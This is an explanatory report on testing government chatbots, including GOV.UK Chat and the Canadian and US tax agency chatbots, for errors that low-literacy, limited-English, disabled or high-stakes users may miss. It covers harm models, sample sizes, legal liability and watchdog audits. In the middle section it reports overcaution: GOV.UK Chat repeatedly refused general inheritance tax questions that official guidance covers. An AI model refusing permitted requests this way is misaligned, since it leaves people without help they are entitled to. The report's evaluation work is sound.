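# Testing Government Chatbots on the Users Least Able to Spot Their Errors

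## Government chatbots and the people who cannot easily check them

Government chatbots answer the public's questions about tax, benefits, housing, visas and health in ordinary conversation, usually through an agency's website or app. Agencies offer them as a quicker alternative to calling a helpline or searching thousands of official pages. Testers check a chatbot by asking it questions and comparing its answers with the rules.

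In May 2026, staff at the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes British tax guidance, tested GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's new chatbot. In one question, they asked, as a pensioner might, whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to give back "my heating payment". The reply opened, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is right for a pensioner with no other income. But the charge that recovers the payment applies when total taxable income is above £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 a year in rent or wages would owe the money. Further down, the reply did suggest checking income against the threshold and linked to the correct page. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), LITRG's staff worried about people who would read only the first line.

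The mistake is hard to catch because the sentence is fluent, comes from the government, and is true for many of the people who would ask the question. Someone who had to ask probably doesn't notice the gap that someone who already knows the rule sees at once.

Systems like this became available to large numbers of people in 2026. GOV.UK Chat opened in May to everyone with the GOV.UK app, which then had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). The United States launched America.gov on 29 September. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources and accepts spoken questions in English, Spanish and French (The News International, 2026, *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*). Ukraine is testing an assistant in its Diia app that the responsible minister describes as providing services inside the chat (Biometric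 Update, *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations*), so an error could lead it to take the wrong action on someone's behalf.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Staff write a scripted chatbot's answers in advance, usually with a link, and attach a menu button or a few keywords to each. When a user types something, the program compares the words with its keywords, picks the answer that fits best and prints it unchanged, so it cannot show a sentence that no official wrote. If the pensioner typed "heating payment" and the only entry was under "winter fuel", the chatbot would probably show an apology and a menu. Unrecognised questions are the typical failure, along with links that no longer work because somebody moved the page. Both are annoying but obvious to the user. A scripted chatbot can also mislead users without their noticing, if the keywords bring up the entry for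 a related rule or nobody has updated the text.

A generative chatbot composes each answer with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text in reply to a prompt. Without other sources, the model relies on its training text. When the Open Data Institute tested general-purpose models on questions from citizens, one of them, Qwen3-32B, gave a pregnant woman the incorrect answer that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland.

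The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches official pages and the language model then answers from them. In October 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a transparency record describing how GOV.UK Chat did this during testing.

1. Before anyone asks anything, the team filters about 700,000 GOV.UK pages down to roughly 100,000, mainly to remove personal data, and cuts these into passages along their headings. A separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
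2. When a question arrives, software scans it for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one.
3. The language model sorts the question into a category, which settles what kind of response should follow.
4. The program converts the question into numbers too, and a search fetches the passages closest to it in meaning.
5. The language model writes an answer from those passages, under instruction to ignore its training data.
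6. A further pass through a language model checks the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. Only a draft that passes reaches the user, with links to the source pages.

Retrieval narrows what the model can draw on, but errors can still enter at several of these steps. The search may fetch the wrong passages, or it may fetch a rule and miss its exception, which can sit under a different heading. The model may also oversimplify the right passage, which is perhaps what happened in the pensioner's case, since the reply linked to the correct guidance.

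One type of result is an invented rule. LITRG's staff asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister and were told it would not. British tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may well be due.

Omitted conditions are harder to see and may be more common. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) attributes many of the answers marked inaccurate to replies that covered only part of a question. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes an exchange about Tax-Free Childcare, a government top-up for parents. Asked what would happen if an income of £99,000 rose by £1,000, the chatbot reportedly replied that the parent would stay eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level. There is a limit of £100,000 of adjusted net income for each parent, which a Treasury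 minister confirmed in a written answer that Parallel Parliament reproduced in *Childcare* (2025). The chatbot's conclusion may have been right, since eligibility ends only above £100,000. But a parent who relied on its reasoning would not realise that another small pay rise, or a little income from savings, could end their eligibility.

The last type is the refusal, where the chatbot declines to answer. Some refusals are sensible, and some are policy. America.gov stopped answering certain political questions within two days of its launch, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). Other refusals are needless. Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, asked GOV.UK Chat several times how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate but never got an answer, even after rewording the question as the chatbot suggested.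 The check against giving advice had apparently blocked a subject on which GOV.UK publishes plenty of general guidance. A person with no other way of asking is then stuck unless the service offers a handoff to a human adviser. GOV.UK Chat could not do this in spring 2026, though the Government Digital Service was working on it.

### Four situations in which checking is hard

Low literacy is difficulty in understanding and using written text. The best international figures come from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, an average of 26% of adults across participating OECD countries scored at or below Level 1 in literacy. Level 1 readers can find a fact on a single page of up to a few hundred words if the task points clearly to it and the page has few distractions.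 Level 2 readers can handle more than one criterion at once. Answers about benefits consist largely of conditions, but the level descriptions do not mention conditional information until Level 4, which only 12% of adults reach.

The task is also harder because the pensioner has to add up several incomes and compare the total with a threshold. OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, published in July 2026, puts the share of adults with low scores in literacy, numeracy or both at 31% on average, 24% in England and 37% in the United States. The survey stops at 65, so it leaves out nearly everyone who might ask about a winter fuel payment. The oldest group tested scored lower than younger adults, which suggests that the share among pensioners is higher.

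People with limited language proficiency have difficulty reading, writing or speaking the service's main language. The usual US count, as defined in the Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024*, includes everyone aged five or over who speaks a language other than English at home and rates their own spoken English below "very well". The institute found that about 27.7 million people met this definition in 2023, more than half of them US citizens. Many more people speak another language at home: 22% of those aged five and over, according to U.S. Census Bureau figures for 2017 to 2021 (2025). Neither figure measures reading ability, which most chatbots require.

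People with limited language proficiency can still be well educated. OECD interviewers used a short questionnaire in 43 languages for people who could not manage the main survey, and 31% of those respondents had education beyond secondary school. They may read very well in another language. Which? explains that GOV.UK Chat offers no translation because the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate.

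The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that 1.3 billion people, about 16% of the world's population, live with a significant disability. Many of them can read a chatbot's answer as easily as anyone, so the figure is of little use for counting the people whose impairment changes how the answer reaches them. A blind person using a screen reader hears the text in order and may stop listening before a caveat in the last sentence. Someone with impaired memory may forget the first condition before reaching the third. For a deaf person whose first language is a sign language, written English may be a second language. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI no substitute for robust and inclusive public services* (2024), a comment on New Zealand's GovGPT trial, groups disability with language, age and poor rural internet access as causes of communication difficulties.

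A question is high-stakes when one mistake can have serious consequences, which depends on the person's circumstances as well as the question. The same "No" about the heating payment costs nothing to a pensioner who lives on a pension alone but leaves one with a part-time job facing an unexpected bill. No census counts the people for whom the stakes are high. Which? warns that a taxpayer who acts on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. The tax authority, HMRC, is bound by its incorrect advice only in narrow cases, and the app's repeated warnings to double-check make a successful appeal unlikely. People seem to sense the risk. The Department for Education's *Designing the work and income questions* cites earlier research in which parents often found questions about work and income stressful, particularly when they feared getting one wrong, and notes that many parents have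 irregular work.

These situations overlap considerably. OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* classes some adults as struggling readers, who read slowly and inaccurately. Migrants make up 38% of this group, and more than 80% of it in Norway and Sweden. Many of the situations are also temporary. Among migrants who could manage only the short questionnaire, 49% had lived in the country for more than five years, compared with 80% of those who completed the full assessment, so many in the first group were probably still learning the language. A bereavement or a newborn can make a competent reader a poor one for some months, often the same months in which that person has to deal with a benefits office.

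### What checking an answer takes

GOV.UK Chat relies on users to check its answers. In the human review field of its transparency record, DSIT describes the user looking at the linked GOV.UK pages. Each answer includes these links and a reminder to use them, which is a reasonable safeguard for confident readers who have time to read the pages.

To check a chatbot's answer, a user first has to read the source page, which takes weaker readers longer. The OECD timed adults as they judged whether single sentences made sense. The strongest readers took about 4 seconds a sentence. Among adults with low skills, native speakers took 5.4 seconds at the median and non-native speakers 7.5, and the slowest quarter of the non-native speakers took nearly 11 seconds or more. If the ratio held for official guidance, a page that takes a strong reader five minutes would take the typical low-skilled non-native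 reader more than nine. The gap is probably wider, since guidance is harder to read than single sentences and the timings exclude people who know the language least.

Even a reader with time to check a reply has to know what to look for. When a reply leaves out a condition, nothing on the screen prompts the reader to search for it. Flanagan's question about rental income brought a fairly good summary that never mentioned the choice between the £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses. A landlord who had never heard of that choice would have no reason to look for it. The people who have found these errors so far all knew the subject before they asked: LITRG's specialists, a personal finance writer and, at the launch, the tax expert Dan Neidle, whose criticisms Horton (2026) relayed in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*.

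Most people in doubt would ask somebody. In its launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the government promised to keep helplines open. But helplines already take around 100,000 calls a day, and the chatbot is partly meant to reduce that load. If the chatbot can't transfer users to a person, they have to leave the chat, join the queue and explain everything again. Asking a friend or relative who knows the system is quicker, but not everyone has one. Someone facing a deadline may not have time for either.

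### The terms testers use

Testers mark a chatbot's replies against a reference answer, which experts have agreed is right. For the pensioner's question, it would be that repayment depends on total taxable income and that the charge applies above £35,000. A reply is accurate if what it states is right, and complete if it includes everything the person needed. A reply can be one without being the other, as the landlord's question shows. Subgroup accuracy is accuracy measured separately for each group of users, for instance on questions as people with limited English type them.

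All of these measures assess the answer, not whether users notice its errors. An undetected error is a wrong or incomplete answer that the user takes to be right, and the detection rate is the share of a chatbot's errors that a given group of users notices. To measure it, experts have to show the answers to people from that group and find out what they believe afterwards. They cannot work it out by marking the answers themselves.

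Users can follow wrong advice (overreliance), as the pensioner would by keeping money that is owed, or ignore right advice (underreliance). LITRG's staff also asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return. The chatbot correctly explained that this was below the £10,000 threshold for savings income, but noted that other factors might still require a return. A saver with no such factors who distrusted that reply might file a needless return or pay an accountant. Warnings can push people from one mistake into the other, so a test that counts only overreliance will make a chatbot look safe even if it scares users away from correct advice.

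Testers can also use simulated users, which are language models told to play members of the public in test conversations. This is cheap and quick, but it is unclear how well a model imitates someone who reads with difficulty. Another method is red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for inputs or situations that make a system fail harmfully. Much red-teaming imitates attackers who try to trick a chatbot into saying something outrageous. For the users described here, the harmful input is more likely to be an honest question that uses the wrong name for a benefit and leaves out a fact needed to answer it.

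## Why an average accuracy score can hide harm

An accuracy score gives every wrong answer the same weight. Two groups can get equally accurate replies from the same chatbot, yet one can be harmed much more if it notices fewer of the errors or loses more by acting on them. The formula below accounts for both differences. It is a simple model made for this report, not an established measure.

harm to a group = questions asked × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × share who act on the answer × cost of acting

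Questions asked is the number of questions the group puts to the chatbot over some period, and the error rate is the share of replies that are wrong or incomplete. One minus the detection rate is the share of those errors that users miss. Among people who miss an error, the share who act is the proportion who then do what the reply implies. That can mean doing nothing, as when a wrong "no" puts someone off claiming a benefit. The cost of acting is their average loss, whether in tax, penalties, missed benefits or something harder to value in money, such as a failed visa application.

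This example uses invented numbers, with 1,000 questions from each of two groups. Group A might be salaried employees who read English easily, and group B people on means-tested benefits who are still learning it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 10% |
| Undetected errors | 40 | 90 |
| Share who act | 90% | 95% |
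| People who act on a wrong answer | 36 | 85.5 |
| Cost of acting, each | £200 | £800 |
| Total harm | £7,200 | £68,400 |

The chatbot would score 90% on accuracy for both groups, yet group B loses 9.5 times as much as group A. Most of the gap arises because each mistake costs group B four times as much and group B misses 90 errors while group A misses 40. The difference in how many people act on a wrong answer adds little.

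A small group can suffer a large share of the harm. If group B asks only 100 of every 1,000 questions, it still bears just over half the losses, £6,840 out of £13,320. Error rates can also differ between groups. If the chatbot gets 8% of group A's questions wrong and 28% of group B's, the overall error rate for the same mix of users is still 10%. A tester who looked only at the average would see no change, although group B's losses would have nearly tripled.

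Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% saves group B £34,200 and group A £3,600, but group B still loses 9.5 times as much as group A. Raising group B's detection rate from 10% to 40% would reduce that ratio to about 6.3. Passing half of group B's questions to advisers who answered them correctly would, on its own, reduce it to 4.75.

But it is a big assumption that advisers will answer correctly. For the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, auditors phoned the country's tax agency 167 times between February and May 2025 with general questions. Agents accurately answered just over 54% of the questions about business tax and benefits, and only 17% of those about individual tax. Sending people to a helpline like that could make things worse, even for those who got through.

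The model also counts a detected error as harmless, but a person who realises that a reply is wrong still has to find the right answer, and people in group B may have nowhere else to look. It leaves out needless refusals and correct advice that users ignore, so it understates the total harm.

### How many answers a test needs

Some agencies lack even the error rate. In June 2026 the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), urged it to develop a way to gauge the accuracy of its debt-collection chat tools, as Glover (2026) reported in *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*. Measuring accuracy properly for one group takes several hundred graded answers. The standard formula is:

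n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

Here n is the number of graded answers, p is the accuracy testers expect, and the margin is how far off they are willing to be. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence: if testers drew many samples of this size, about 95% of the results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 3 percentage points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 384.2, so testers need 385 answers.

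Testers need about 385 marked answers per group for a margin of error of 3 points, so reporting on four groups takes 1,540. A margin of 1 point takes nine times as many answers, about 3,460 per group. If testers mark only 385 answers altogether and a tenth of them come from group B, they have about 38 for that group and a margin of roughly 9.5 points. A measured score of 90% for group B could then mean a true accuracy of 81% or one close to 100%.

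Comparing two groups is harder still. With 385 answers from each, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.2 points, so testers could easily miss a real gap of 3 points.

The formula also assumes that testers draw questions at random from those the group asks, and that each answer adds new information. If they ask 50 questions eight times each and the chatbot leaves out the same condition every time, they learn little more from all 400 answers than from the first 50.

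Detection rates need the largest samples, because only wrong answers count towards them. At a 10% error rate, 385 replies contain about 38 errors. If a group notices 60% of errors, an estimate based on 38 errors has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Testers can instead collect known wrong answers and show them to people from the group. Researchers have measured detection directly among caseworkers, who probably notice more errors than the public would.

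The sample formula fails for severe errors, such as telling someone who qualifies for housing help that they do not. If testers find none, p and the margin are both 0, as though they had proved the chatbot safe. Statisticians instead use the rule of three. If an error has not occurred in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The rule comes from the probability of seeing no severe errors in a test. If a chatbot makes severe errors at a rate p, the chance of n answers without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 answers the limit is 1%, so a chatbot that made severe errors in 1% of its answers would still give 300 answers without one about one time in twenty.

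If testers find no severe errors in 300 answers, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 1,000 answers a month on a service that handles 100,000 questions. If the 300 answers are split equally among four groups, each group has 75, and finding no severe errors in one group leaves open a rate of about 4%. To show that severe errors affect fewer than one answer in 1,000 for a single group, testers need about 3,000 answers without any. They can find severe errors with fewer answers by choosing questions likely to provoke them, but then they can't tell how often ordinary users will encounter one.

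### Who pays for a wrong official answer

The harm from acting on a wrong answer depends partly on whether the agency or the user bears the loss. From 2019 to 2023, the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied the automated tools that US federal agencies use to explain the law (*Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*, 2025). They call it "simplexity" when an agency presents complicated law as though it were simple, without changing the law itself.

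The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant is a scripted tool that asks a fixed series of questions. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) describe a user who picks "artificial teeth" from its list of dental expenses and is told, without qualification, that the cost is deductible. Under the statute, cosmetic dental work is deductible only if it corrects a deformity caused by a congenital abnormality, an injury or a disfiguring disease. Someone who had new teeth fitted purely to look better would get the same answer.

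Blank and Osofsky also interviewed officials who ran such tools. The officials were confident in the answers because staff had vetted each one, and one official insisted that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate". Some believed users did not really rely on the tools, and all agreed that users had no legal right to. Agencies judged the tools mainly by surveying users and counting unrecognised questions, neither of which would reveal when an answer had misled someone in unusual circumstances.

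Blank and Osofsky did not interview users, so their interviews are evidence of what agencies believed, not of how often people were harmed. The interviews also predate public generative chatbots, since the officials said that staff approved every answer in advance. An agency that adopts a generative chatbot gives up that approval, so it can no longer argue that its answers cannot be wrong, but it can still argue that users are not entitled to rely on them.

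Someone who follows tax advice that is too generous faces a bill, with interest, if an audit finds the mistake, while someone who follows advice that is too strict overpays and may never find out. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) discusses Blank and Osofsky's example of a college swimmer who uses the Interactive Tax Assistant and gets the answer, perhaps wrong, that her scholarship is taxable. If she discovers the mistake after the deadline for correcting her return, her reliance on the tool will not extend the deadline.

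The IRS also audits low-paid workers at a higher rate. Cauble reports that for the 2017 tax year, it audited 1% of returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and 0.3% of other returns. If a chatbot's answer is too generous, the IRS is therefore more likely to find the error on a low-paid worker's return.

According to the IRS's *General overview of taxpayer reliance*, people owe the tax even if an official web page was wrong about their case, but they escape some penalties, including the one for negligence, if they relied on the page reasonably and in good faith. The IRS lists forms, instructions, publications and web pages as informal guidance, but not chatbots. A chatbot's reply on IRS.gov might count as a web page, but a user cannot be sure.

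A stronger protection covers written advice. Under section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code, the IRS must cancel a penalty that results from its own erroneous advice if the taxpayer asked a specific written question and gave adequate and accurate information. A question typed into a chatbot arguably meets the first condition. But the advice must come from "an officer or employee" of the IRS, and on a plain reading a chatbot is neither. The protection also covers only penalties and other additions to tax, so the taxpayer still owes the tax itself.

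The Social Security Administration's regulation *When an individual is "without fault" in an entitlement overpayment* protects people who accept money they were not entitled to because an official source misinformed them about the rules. Under *20 CFR 404.512* (2016), the agency waives repayment in these cases.

By contrast, NCDHHS's *Agency Error (AE) Claims* (2017), part of North Carolina's manual for caseworkers, requires staff to recover food assistance overpayments that the agency caused, since the issue is "not who made the mistake, but rather who used the benefits". The Colorado Department of Human Services' *Colorado SNAP Claims Handbook* (2025) also requires a claim against the household whatever the reason for the overpayment, subject to certain thresholds. Neither manual deals specifically with chatbot advice. But a household that received too much food assistance because a chatbot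 misinformed it would probably have to repay the money, whereas a pensioner misled about Social Security might keep it. The chatbot could be equally accurate in both cases, but acting on its errors could cost the household more.

In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal made a private company pay for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a refund. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

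Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Users of GOV.UK Chat have to do a very similar check if they follow its reminder to read the linked pages.

The decision would not transfer easily to a government agency, however. Rivers held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, and someone asking about benefits is not a customer in that sense. The ruling also carries limited weight because, as Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. Moffatt kept a screenshot, spent months emailing the airline and argued the case without a lawyer. Many people who misread a chatbot's answer would struggle to do the same.

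Blank and Osofsky want agencies to carry more of the risk. When a tool gives everyone the same statement, they would let users hold the agency to it. When the answer depends on facts the user enters, they would protect users only from penalties, partly because people could enter false facts to get the answer they wanted. In most conversations with a generative chatbot, users would get only this weaker protection.

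Cauble doubts that the distinction suits the Interactive Tax Assistant, because the IRS can foresee every combination of its fixed questions and answers. But the agency cannot know in advance what a generative chatbot will tell each person. Blank and Osofsky also propose a downloadable record of each conversation, which is more important for a generative chatbot because without one, a user may be unable to prove what it told them.

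### Where the model can mislead

Error rates and detection rates are linked, so one objection to the model is that it should not multiply them as though they were separate. Cauble argues that automated guidance handles exceptional cases badly, and that well-advised people are better at recognising that their own case is exceptional. The people most likely to get a wrong answer may therefore be the least able to spot it.

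If testers measure detection on the errors the chatbot actually makes with that group, multiplying the error rate by the share of errors that users miss still gives the proportion of replies that are wrong and unnoticed, even when the two rates are related. The result can be misleading if testers use a convenient set of wrong answers instead. Suppose, again with hypothetical numbers, that users notice 50% of invented rules but only 10% of missing conditions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 30%. If 90% of the chatbot's real errors are missing conditions and the rest are invented rules, the true rate is 14%, and users miss 86 errors in every 100 rather than 70.

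The link also means that halving the error rate may not halve the harm. Developers tend to hear about the errors that users notice. If they fixed 50 of the 60 errors that group A had spotted, the error rate would fall from 10% to 5%, but the 40 undetected errors would still cause £7,200 of harm. Group A's detection rate would drop to 20%. A more accurate chatbot might also make people less careful. *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), a set of recommendations from ACUS, the US body that advises agencies on procedure, warns that guidance which seems personal may lead users to rely on it too much.

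Adding every missing condition to an answer may not fix the problem. Cauble asked people without tax expertise whether a man with breathing difficulties could deduct the cost of leaving a smoky city on his doctor's advice. Of 176 people who read the relevant passage of an IRS publication, 77% concluded that he could not. Of 174 who answered the Interactive Tax Assistant's questions, which could end before the user saw a key exclusion, 53% reached the same conclusion. The law is uncertain here, so the experiment does not show which group was right, but the format changed what people believed. In another scenario, about a prize, the fuller text included irrelevant details that readers could mistake for relevant ones. Testers therefore need to measure error and detection again whenever designers change how much an answer contains.

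The other objection is that each group contains different kinds of people. "People with limited English" includes both a newly arrived engineer and someone who left school at ten, and a single detection rate for both hides their differences just as an overall accuracy score does. A label can do more damage if the service applies it to individuals. For example, the service might infer from someone's spelling that they need a simpler answer, then leave out a condition to shorten it.

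Testers can reduce the problem by grouping people by whatever affects a factor in the formula. They can measure how well participants read official English instead of inferring it from nationality, and sort questions by what is at stake. Cauble suggests that agencies ask users anonymously whether they are planning something or filing a return. Someone who starts an MBA because of a wrong answer about tax relief can't easily undo the decision, whereas someone filing after finishing the course mainly faces the tax they would have owed anyway.

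Dropping demographic labels altogether would still be a mistake. *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky 2021) calls for research into how reliance on informal guidance varies with income, race and other characteristics. Labels can also matter because an agency's own actions affect groups differently. Cauble cites an estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers between 2.9 and 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. If so, the same over-generous answer costs Black taxpayers more on average, even if they notice just as many errors.

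## Watchdog audits of tax agency chatbots

Two public watchdogs, one in Canada and one in the United States, have recently published tests of scripted tax agency chatbots. The Canadian auditors asked questions and marked the answers. The American inspectors clicked through the chatbot's menus and checked the agency's statistics.

The Canadian test was a small part of the audit in which auditors phoned the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA). They asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions. The CRA had launched Charlie in February 2020, and by late 2025 the public had asked it more than 18 million questions, according to *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025).

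### Six questions for Charlie

The Auditor General of Canada reported in October 2025 that auditors had asked Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, two questions each on individual tax, benefits and business tax. Charlie answered two of the six accurately. Its replies were mostly short and gave little context. Other public AI tools, which the auditors did not name, answered five accurately.

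A score of two out of six is weak evidence about Charlie's accuracy. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples, runs from about 10% to 70%. The CRA told Parliament that its testers had once measured Charlie against an accuracy threshold of 70%. A chatbot that is 70% accurate would get two or fewer of six questions right about 7% of the time. Six questions are too few to establish the claim in the headline of Nardi's article that the chatbot is "wrong most of the time", though it may be true.

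The comparison with the public tools isn't much firmer. The scores would best support a difference if the public tools beat Charlie on three questions and tied with it on the rest. Even then, if the two were equally good, one or the other would win all three by chance about one time in four.

Charlie did poorly partly because of what the CRA had loaded into it. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told MPs that it held only general information about personal income tax, so it struggled with business questions (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). If it failed both business questions, it answered two of the other four correctly. A shop owner with a payroll question has no way of knowing what the agency put in, though a developer might think it unfair to test a chatbot on material it never had. The published result does not show whether Charlie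 admitted that it couldn't help or gave a wrong answer, a difference that matters a great deal to the shop owner.

The audit made no recommendation about Charlie. Its recommendation on accuracy concerned how the CRA evaluates its phone agents. When the MP Anthony Housefather pointed this out, Hogan replied that it was up to the agency's managers to decide whether to improve or drop the chatbot.

### What a caller would have got instead

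Hogan told reporters that Charlie was "a little more accurate" than an agent on personal tax, as CJME reported. She was comparing Charlie's 33% across three subjects with the agents' 17% on their worst one. The auditors' other figures for agents are higher:

| Subject | Auditors' calls: accurate | Auditors' calls: complete | Recorded general calls: accurate | Recorded general calls: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
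| Individual tax | 17% | 17% | 50% | 38% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| Business tax | 54% | 31% | 80% | 80% |

If the three subjects are weighted equally, as they were in Charlie's test, the agents' accuracy on the auditors' calls averages about 42%. That is slightly higher than Charlie's accuracy, but Charlie was asked only six questions, so the order could easily be reversed.

The auditors sampled the recorded calls, which are conversations between agents and real callers, from the CRA's database. In *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), its briefing for the parliamentary hearing, the Canada Revenue Agency called the auditors' 167 calls a small sample and said its own reviewers had found 94% of calls accurate. Each recorded-call figure in the two right-hand columns probably comes from even fewer calls, about ten, because the auditors sampled 51 recordings per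 subject and only about a fifth of answered calls are general enquiries. The questions in the recorded calls may also have been easier, since a general enquiry can be a request for another office's contact details.

Many people who phoned the CRA instead of using Charlie would not have reached an agent. In the year to March 2025, the CRA received about 23 million calls about individual tax. Agents answered 31% of them, and the other callers hung up or ended up in the automated phone system. If agents were as inaccurate as in the auditors' own calls, about 5 of every 100 calls led to an accurate answer to a general question. If they did as well as in the recordings, about 15 did. Many people called more than once, so a person's chance of eventually getting an answer was better than these figures suggest.

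By the auditors' figures, the phone line gave 26 wrong answers per 100 questions. A chatbot that really was right 90% of the time would give only 10, and far more right answers. But callers who never get through at least know that their question is still unanswered. If the chatbot is much less accurate for people who write unclear questions, many people who would have got no answer by phone could get a wrong one without noticing.

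An agent can also ask the caller for a missing fact, an ability these percentages don't measure. The phone line can still be hard to use. In one recording, the agent spent nine minutes trying to confirm the identity of a 90-year-old caller, who struggled to find and recall the right details, before remarking that it was "taking too long". The experts quoted in CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) thought it risky for the agency to turn to AI while its own staff struggled to give accurate answers. That seems right for anyone who will need a handoff, because the chatbot can only pass them to the same agents. But for someone who cannot get through at all, waiting for the phone lines to improve means going longer without help.

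### The generative Charlie

By the time the audit came out, the CRA was already replacing the chatbot the auditors had tested. A trial version with generative AI answered more than 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025, using about 6,000 of the agency's web pages. The agency extended it to more topics on 7 November, according to the CRA's *100-day Service Improvement Plan*. The agency planned for it to use over 18,000 pages, including material for businesses, which would fill the gap Hogan described.

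The CRA told Parliament that testing before release suggested an accuracy of "approximately 90%". Nardi's article does not report how many questions the testing included, who wrote them, or how testers marked answers that were right but incomplete. The agency added that it would have to review every transcript to say exactly how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly.

A random sample of transcripts would give a good estimate of the chatbot's accuracy, and a separate sample from each group of users would give an estimate for that group. Only an exact count would need every transcript. The CRA reviewed more than 130,000 phone calls in 2024–25, so it could easily mark a few hundred chats. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle. The agency tells users that it does not store their chat history and keeps their questions only temporarily, so reviewers might have to draw the sample while the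 chats still exist.

There is also reason to have someone outside the agency do the marking. The auditors rechecked a sample of 51 of the CRA's own quality reviews of phone calls. The agency had rated every business tax call in the sample accurate and complete. The auditors agreed that 90% were accurate but found only 50% complete. For benefits calls, the agency's figure was 80%, and the auditors found 60% complete. If testers marked the chatbot's answers the way the agency marked these calls, some of the chatbot answers counted in its 90% would be missing a condition.

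Later figures mostly measure use. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that the chatbot received 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026. At 90% accuracy, about 66,000 of the answers would have been wrong or incomplete. The one later test of accuracy covered only nine conversations. According to a summary, AllMind AI's *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*, the tax expert Joseph Devaney found one plainly wrong response, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 57% to 98%. Devaney also noticed that the chatbot struggled with vague prompts, for example about reporting bare trusts, simple legal arrangements in which one person holds property for another.

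The Canada Revenue Agency's advice to users suggests that it knows about this weakness. *CRA's online chat services* asks them to write complete sentences, keep to one topic, avoid slang, and ask "When are individual taxes due?" rather than "When are taxes due?" People who write English or French with difficulty are the least likely to manage this, and someone who doesn't know that different taxes have different deadlines has no reason to add the word "individual". Canada.ca (2025) reported that in a trial of a separate assistant for the whole Canadian government, accuracy was lower for questions in languages other than English and French.

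The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) describes the chatbot's answers as information to use "at your own risk". It can cancel penalties and interest when it has given a taxpayer incorrect information, but it decides case by case. The chatbot can pass people to a live agent only if they have signed in to the agency's online portal, and only on weekdays between 8 am and 8 pm. Those agents do not handle rental income, capital gains or the affairs of someone who has died. Signing in is a common difficulty, since 45% of the account-specific questions in the auditors' recorded calls concerned problems with the portal. In *The level of service you can expect from the CRA*, the agency still asks people to try the chatbot before they phone.

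### The IRS collection chatbot

The US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) examines the IRS chatbot for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. The chatbot is scripted and has run in English and Spanish since December 2021. At the end of a session, users can move to a live chat with an employee. Most of these users are already in trouble with the IRS, so the stakes are high for them.

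In March 2025 the inspectors followed 206 process flows, the paths through the menus from the opening prompt to the closing survey. They judged that 29 (14%) could be improved. Some led to a broken link, and one offered a form to download with no instructions for filling it in.

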